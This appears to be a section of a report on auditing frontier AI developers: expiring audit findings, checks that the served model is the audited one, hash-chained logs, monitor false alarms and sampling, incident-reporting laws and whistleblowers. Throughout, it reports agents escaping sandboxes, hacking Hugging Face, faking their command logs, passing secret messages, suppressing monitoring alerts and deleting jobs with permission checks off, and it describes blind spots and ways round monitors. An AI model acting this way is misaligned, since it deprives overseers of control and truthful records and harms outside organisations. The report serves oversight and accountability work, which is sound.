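Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how well the results of a fairness audit still applied a year later. In September 2025 Facchini asked models from four companies whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. A year later two of the models had been shut down and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Facchini gave it the same prompts and found that the overall pattern of its biases had changed by more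 than chance would explain. Its preference for graduates of elite universities seemed to shrink by about a fifth, and a preference for French names seemed to vanish, although the evidence for each change on its own was weaker. Facchini could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

Every model favoured elite graduates in every run, but DeepSeek's newer model did so in a different way. Among the founders they funded, the old model gave elite graduates about €30,000 more than the others, and the new one only about €9,000 more. But the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the size of the investments would have reported a large improvement.

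Providers do not have to give customers much warning of such changes. The notice they promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral promised six months and gave three. Providers can also change a system without changing its model. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, and the new filter could invalidate an earlier audit of the system's safeguards.

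### Findings with an expiry date

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changes, the finding is suspended until someone reviews it. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, adds a time limit, so a review takes place when the period ends or a stated condition changes, whichever comes first.

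If staff stopped a developer's agents within a minute in all 300 trials in March, an auditor might declare that finding valid until September for one model version, on listed machines, with listed permissions. If the developer let the agents start copies of themselves on new machines in May, the finding would lapse then.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. If every software update triggered a review, findings would lapse almost as soon as auditors published them, but a developer allowed to decide for itself could class most updates as minor.

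Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change:

- Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Scheduled checks are easy to plan, but the developer can prepare for them.
- A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a review. This works only if the auditor hears about the event.
- Software would continuously watch the model's settings and behaviour. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), this brings problems to light sooner and spares staff repeated requests for documents, but it takes upfront investment, constant maintenance and skills that internal audit teams often lack.

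*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously and report at least quarterly, with periodic visits only as an interim measure. Continuous work seems right for monitoring AI agents, which developers reconfigure all the time, but having scarce evaluators reread an unchanged board policy every week would be a poor use of their time. Software could instead alert the auditor whenever a declared condition changes, which would take less of the evaluators' time and would not rely on the developer to report the change.

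### Confirming that the model is the same

A company can also continue to rely on an old audit while serving the audited model to some customers and a cheaper or less safe one to others. The simplest way to check for this is to compare the answers customers receive with those the audited model would give.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the audited model. The auditor uses the audited model's word probabilities to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which tends to make all the answers more surprising or less so. The auditor corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The test raises an alarm if there are more of these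 than different settings alone would produce.

The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on 26 apparently honest services running two open models. The researchers then simulated companies that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these companies in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and the median was 99%. But it never caught them, even with 400 requests, in one combination where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. That version was much easier to catch when another company ran it, so the detection rate depends on how a company runs the substitute as well as which one it chooses.

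This kind of audit costs less than 16 cents in requests, so an auditor could repeat it every week. But with a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, weekly audits would wrongly flag an honest company between three and four times a year. An alarm therefore justifies another test with new questions, but not an accusation.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest company could also recognize the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. In their tests, classifiers trained to recognize models by their writing did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed copy of the original. Compression saves money and may subtly alter a model's safety. The auditor of a closed frontier model also needs the weights, or the developer's help, to calculate the probabilities.

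An auditor with access to the developer's servers can compare files instead of answers. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a digest, and changing one number in the file produces a completely different digest. If the weights on the server have the same digest as the audited weights, they are the same weights. The auditor also needs digests of the filters, instructions and tools around the model. Even if every digest matches, this does not prove that the server used those files to answer customers.

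Hardware attestation can supply that proof for a particular machine. A suitable chip calculates the digest of the software and weights as they load, then signs it with a secret key that the operator cannot extract. The auditor checks the signature and compares the digest with the audited one. A company could still answer some customers from a different machine, so customers would need a signature tied to each answer. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish mathematically that a model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but they take far too much computation for large models, and Cai and colleagues regard attestation as more practical. Attestation depends on special hardware and the provider's cooperation. Until developers adopt it widely, auditors will have to combine digests, unannounced visits and statistical tests.

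### Logs that reveal tampering

Auditors who return after six months depend on the developer's records of what happened in between. A developer could edit those records, but a technique called a hash chain makes edits visible. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which each entry has a digest calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's digest. The table shows a toy chain for a daily count of safety alerts. Each digest is the remainder when 31 times the previous digest, plus the day's alerts, is divided by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value of 5.

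| Day | Alerts | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31 × 5 + 4 = 159 | 62 |
| 2 | 9 | 31 × 62 + 9 = 1,931 | 88 |
| 3 | 2 | 31 × 88 + 2 = 2,730 | 14 |

Suppose a manager wants to hide the nine alerts on day 2.

1. The manager changes the 9 to 0. The digest for day 2 should now be 79, but the log still has 88, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch.
2. The manager replaces 88 with 79. Now the digest for day 3 should be 26, but the log has 14.
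3. The manager replaces 14 with 26, and the whole chain is consistent again. But the auditor wrote down 14 on the evening of day 3 and can see that somebody has rewritten the log.

The toy digest is easy to forge, because 106 alerts on day 2 would give the same digest as 9. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second entry with the same SHA-256 digest.

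The auditor needs its copy of the latest digest because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges, someone who controls both the log and the software that checks it can rewrite the entries and recalculate the chain. That person can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The auditor should therefore also record the number of entries, and should collect both the digest and the count often. If it collected them monthly, the manager would have up to a month to rewrite new entries undetected.

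A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the record of what they would have flagged. This lasted 11 months, until April 2026, and affected about 50,000 outside contractors who rated Anthropic's models. A hash-chained log of the flags would have passed every check, because nobody had altered it.

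A chain will also preserve a false entry. METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and found that agents had learned to fake the records of their commands. Charnock and colleagues report that these techniques affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, and that an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing. An auditor has to compare the log with a separate source that the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic or computing bills, to catch such gaps.

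### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a developer's software screens 10 million sessions a day, and one session in a million involves a violation. The software detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions. Each day it will catch 9 of the 10 violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 will be correct. If each flagged session took ten minutes to read, the developer would need more than 200 full-time reviewers.

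A second stage can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a stronger model rereads every flagged session, keeps 90% of the real violations and discards 99% of the false alarms.

| | Violations flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| After the second stage | 8.1 | About 100 | 7.5% | 1.9 |

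Two or three people could now read all the alarms. But the developer has to pay to run the stronger model on 10,000 sessions a day, and misses almost twice as many violations, about 330 more a year. The calculation assumes that the second model does not make the same mistakes as the first. If both flagged the same chemistry homework as weapons research, and the second discarded only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 a day would remain and the developer would need about 40 reviewers.

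Anthropic carried out a staged search of this kind after discovering its missing filters. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 reread all 133 million exchanges, and that the model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's staff had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. People read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Human review was easy because the model flagged only about nine exchanges in a million. But the result is reassuring only if the model would have flagged most of the dangerous exchanges, which the reviewers could not establish by reading the 62.

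OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents also raises few alarms. By March 2026, it had screened tens of millions of sessions over five months. IT Brief Australia reports that about 1,000 sessions produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and that none produced an alert of the highest severity. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is useful evidence, but employees report only what they notice, and the violations that matter most may be those that both people and monitors miss.

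### What developers disclose about monitoring

The rates above apply only to sessions that the monitor reads. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives these sampling rates from the appendix.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | All, but only the model's output |
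| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5%, only the model's output |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other programmed requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If sampling is random, a misbehaving agent that makes 100 requests in that traffic has an 18% chance of having at least one read, and an agent that makes 1,000 has an 86% chance. Sparse sampling is therefore fairly good at finding long campaigns but very poor at finding a single destructive command.

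Some activity is never sampled. The post describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the activity because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

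Outsiders have also found gaps. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found that it did not cover agents started by other agents. Changing a single setting could also make an agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. Anthropic has since patched some of these weaknesses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic has extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. To test that claim, an auditor would first need to know how the company counts use.

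OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. A coverage figure means little unless the developer says which activities the total excludes. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

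Companies disclose less about what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic's filters pass about 50 cases a week to researchers. Charnock and colleagues note that the company has not extensively evaluated this human review, and that it sometimes changes the filters without checking how many real violations the new filters discard. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of misbehaviour in tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much of what the monitors catch is then missed in filtering or human review.

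The public also has little independent confirmation of these figures. METR staff reviewed the report's section on misalignment, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They could therefore identify weak arguments but could not check whether figures such as the sampling rate were correct. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

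Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months and has begun to add shorter ones. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other cases, a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Unlike a coverage percentage, reports like this give auditors specific events to look for in the logs.

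### The cost in privacy

Reading the work of a company's own agents intrudes on relatively few people. Reading customers' conversations is more intrusive, because they may contain medical questions, legal advice or trade secrets.

Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had chosen not to have their data kept. The August report argues that an attacker can spread a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon over many requests that each look harmless. It also describes thieves who used a customer's stolen access key to attack that customer, and says the company caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The blog post predicts that some customers in heavily regulated industries will leave.

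In the example of 10 million sessions, reviewers would read about 36,500 innocent sessions a year to find roughly 3,000 violations. Without the second, automated stage, they would read more than 3.6 million innocent sessions. That stage therefore protects privacy and saves labour, but software still scans everyone's sessions, and thieves or courts could obtain whatever the company stores.

Storing user sessions seems justified for finding people who are building weapons or hacking hospitals, but not for catching minor breaches of the terms of service. Storage also adds little when a single request reveals the violation, because a filter can check the request as it arrives. A developer could reasonably keep data only for its most dangerous models, delete unflagged sessions after 30 days and log each time an employee opens a stored session.

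Auditors can test the monitoring without reading any customer's conversations. They can send 100 staged violations through the live system and count how many reach a human reviewer. If 90 do, the true rate for violations of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%, though real offenders may try harder to hide.

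## Reporting incidents and violations

When monitoring reveals that a model has done something it should not have, the developer must decide whether to report it outside the company. California and the European Union now require reports of some incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. Lawmakers have had to settle which events count, how quickly the developer must report them, who may read the report, and whether an honest report protects anyone from punishment.

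### Noticing an incident

An AI developer may learn of an incident later than the victim does. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own agents had done it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

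Reporting deadlines in California start when the developer discovers the incident, and those in the EU's Code of Practice start when the developer learns of its model's involvement. These rules are fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but they give developers with poor monitoring more time to report, and the deadline never starts if the developer doesn't notice the incident.

Victims and bystanders can fill some of the gap. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use. Under SB 53, the office must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's.

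### Harm and near misses

An aviation accident shows why near misses matter. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A rule that required reports only of fatal events would have produced no report until the TWA crash.

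Near misses are far more common than disasters. A company with 1,000 busy agents could produce hundreds of minor violations a day, and officials who received reports of them all would struggle to find the few that mattered.

SB 53 leans heavily towards harm. The text in AGORA lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
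- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

Under SB 53, only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been harmed. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to injury or another trigger applied.

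The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results, but these include serious harm to property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is hurt. The table lists the Code's deadlines, taken from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, with those of the American laws.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first notice | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
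|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
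| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The same incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office | None of its own, but signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act |

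Illinois's SB 315 also makes developers report incidents to the state. Article 73 of the EU Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, to report incidents to national authorities.

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

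KQED explains this by saying that the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could still have argued that this behaviour did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but the question was less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. He gave that answer about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their report.

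The developer makes this judgement first, and the state may never learn that the question arose. A trigger based on a visible event, such as unauthorized entry to another organization's computers, would leave less room for argument.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The law would also need to require reporting, because a developer could monitor for such conduct and still not have to report it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

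### One event under four sets of rules

Suppose a frontier model is doing ordinary coding work inside a large American developer that also sells its models in Europe. The model switches off the software that records its commands, uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's network and copies 40,000 patient records. The hospital's booking system stops working for six hours, but nobody is hurt. The developer discovers all this on March 1, 2027.

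The table gives the latest date for a first notice in this case and in three variations on it.

| What happened | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event as described | March 16, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | March 4, probably on the same condition | March 6 |
| A patient also died because of the outage | March 16, or March 2 if other patients are still in imminent danger | March 4 | March 6 for the breach, March 11 for the death |
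| Nobody was hurt, and the model was in a test designed to provoke deception | No report | Probably no report | March 6 |
| The hospital's defences kept the model out | March 16, on the same condition as before | March 4, probably on the same condition | Probably no report |

Illinois defines catastrophic risk in almost the same terms as California, so a developer there would face a similar argument over the deception.

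Which jurisdiction is strictest depends on the case. The EU requires a report of the original break-in whether or not it suggests a catastrophic risk. If the attack on the hospital fails, California may require a report when the EU does not, because deceiving the developer can still count. To follow all these laws with one internal rule, a company would have to report every break-in, death and serious attempt at deception within 72 hours, and sooner when lives were at risk. Officials may hear from the hospital first, since European data protection law gives it 72 hours to report the loss of personal data.

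Many harmful uses of AI would not qualify under SB 53. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) notes that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Someone can plan a shooting while using a chatbot without causing the developer to lose control of its model, so a case like this could fall outside all four of the law's triggers.

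### The first notice and the fuller account

A developer that has to report within two or three days will get things wrong. It may not know how many machines its agents reached, or whether a log is genuine. But if it waits until it is sure, other possible victims have less time to change their passwords.

The EU deals with this by asking for several reports. As act legal explains, the developer reports what it knows, records what is missing, and sends an update every four weeks. The Code then requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

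California requires much less. Its form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" send an amended report. It could therefore meet its reporting duty with a paragraph written on day 15, before it understood the cause, and never update it. To learn more, regulators would have to know what questions to ask.

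Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, faced consequences for an incomplete first report of a crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The company's early reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about it by the day after the crash.

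California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal safety agency $1.5 million, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to filing a false report. The suspension probably harmed Cruise more than either payment, because its driverless cars could no longer operate in its home state.

### Protecting people who report

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a gentler approach to pilots who report their own mistakes. After the TWA crash, it set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then warn the industry about hazards described in the reports. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still record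 the violation, but it will normally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence.

The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Airlines must still report accidents immediately to a separate body. Forgiving a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude is therefore consistent with fining Cruise, which left the worst fact out of a mandatory report about an injured woman.

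Frontier AI has compulsory incident reporting but very little protected reporting. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it gives developers no immunity for reporting promptly. AI also has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation, so an engineer at an AI company can report a near miss only through the employer or as a whistleblower.

The aviation system would be hard to copy because AI incident reports are harder to anonymize. Aviation's system receives about 100,000 reports a year from an enormous number of flights, so removing a pilot's name is usually enough to hide their identity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so engineers at any of them could probably guess which rival had lost control of a swarm of agents, even if the report called it "Developer A".

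### What developers have reported so far

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported to California. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with anonymized totals, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on January 1, 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

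A total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had judged every incident to be below the threshold, or that they had ignored the law. According to CalMatters (2025), the office can share the reports themselves, possibly with redactions, with legislators and the governor. They could then check developers' reasons for reporting an incident, but not their reasons for leaving one unreported. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment think tank on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

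The European Commission has confirmed one report, which OpenAI filed after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson would not give the filing date. The agents took over the wiki in the spring, and Reuters revealed OpenAI's involvement months later. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" because they don't know when it realized what had happened or when it filed the report.

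Most of what the public knows comes from announcements that no law required:

- Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model, challenged by a researcher in April to break out of an isolated system and send a message, had done so and then found a way to reach the wider internet.
- OpenAI announced on July 20 that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The announcement about Hugging Face came the next day.
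- Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organizations.
- Meta later reported that its systems, too, had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers.
- OpenAI said in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The companies deserve some credit for these valuable disclosures, but each chose what to include and when to publish. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that the other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta's later disclosure supported this warning.

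Developers also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help one company avoid another's failure, much as a warning from United might have helped TWA. The institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement, and it found no published OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

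### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He then subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company on November 16. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

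Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint describes a few serious ones, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Without a full list, outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many involved an agent that went somewhere it should not have but did no damage.

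The state says it does not know either. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the material OpenAI did send included public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

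OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major developers have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) that the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support the claim that other developers have the same problem, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI withheld details from investigators. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

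The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than frontier AI. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations differently. If SB 53 covered the incidents, 80 failures to report could bring penalties of up to $80 million. For OpenAI, a court order changing how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

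Bonta drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures to build his case. Lawyers at other developers might conclude that their companies should publish less. The state could weaken that incentive by treating prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for leniency and making concealment a separate violation, as aviation regulators in effect do.

### Databases and rising counts

Researchers who want to compare incidents across companies mostly use public databases. People submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, usually with press reports, and its editors check the submissions. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to find incidents in the news.

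Both databases reflect what journalists choose to cover. An embarrassing chatbot error at a famous company is likely to be included, because customers can photograph it and journalists like to report such stories. An incident in which an agent disables a monitor inside a data centre will be included only if the developer or a member of staff tells somebody. Coverage also depends on the language in which an incident is reported and on whether victims know that AI was involved. Researchers can use such a database to learn how AI systems fail, but they should not use it to estimate how often they fail or which company is safest.

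The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is meant to standardize incident reports, because each authority currently asks for different facts. It has 29 criteria, including what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing. Seven of the criteria are mandatory, but the framework does not require anyone to file a report. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The European Commission wants its reporting rules for high-risk systems to align with the framework. Common fields would let an official in Brussels recognize that an event in California resembled one in Germany.

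Better reporting will also increase the number of reported incidents. Suppose that developers have 100 incidents in one year and report 10% of them, then have 80 the next year and report half. The number of reports would quadruple, from 10 to 40, even though the number of incidents fell by a fifth.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 80 or more cases. The company began a wider review of its agents' activity after July, and searching old logs turns up old incidents. Some of the rise from one famous attack to more than 80 cases must come from that search. Some may also come from more agents doing more dangerous things, but the count alone can't show how much each contributed.

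Auditors can stage incidents to estimate what share developers detect and report. If that share rises from 10% to 50%, auditors can correct the reported totals in the example and find that incidents fell from 100 to 80. They can also divide incidents by hours of agent activity, since a company that runs ten times as many agents should expect more incidents. Severe incidents are harder to hide, so if reports of minor incidents rise sharply while reports of serious harm stay level, better reporting is a more likely explanation than an increase in incidents.

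### Protected channels for insiders

Some violations will reach an authority only if an employee reports them, because the company has decided that they do not count or wants to hide them. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report.

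These provisions do not cover outside contractors or an engineer on another team who discovers a falsified safety test. The engineer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That is a serious limitation because much dangerous conduct in the field is legal. Illinois's SB 315 has its own whistleblower protections.

The EU's channel is open to more people. Pimlico's *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026) describes a tool that lets anyone professionally connected to a model provider write anonymously in any EU language and upload documents through a secure inbox. Investigators can also use the inbox to ask an anonymous source follow-up questions. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees.

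An anonymous reporter can be easy to identify when only five people at the company knew about the incident. Legal protection is also slow, because an employee who loses their job may have to spend months proving why. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to independent evaluators such as METR, although an evaluator working inside the company may be the outsider best able to understand the employee's findings.

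### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

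Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' joint letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, states that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said the company had never fired anyone for doing so. They did not explain what the three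 had shared or with whom, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI may have found a leak that it cannot describe without making matters worse, or it may have applied a vague policy to three people whose criticism had become inconvenient. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators, who had not seen the investigation, believed the researchers.

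Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR and Apollo Research among the four assessors it announced in November, but its terms restrict which employees Apollo may talk to. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to those terms.

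A developer could reduce the uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator, and by putting any accusation of a breach in writing. It could also let employees speak to evaluators in confidence. The evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but would not have to reveal who spoke to them.

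## Investigating a serious incident

A developer can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline by stating that its model broke into another company's computers. But preventing another break-in requires explaining why the first one happened, and most of the evidence belongs to the developer, whose own decisions are in question.

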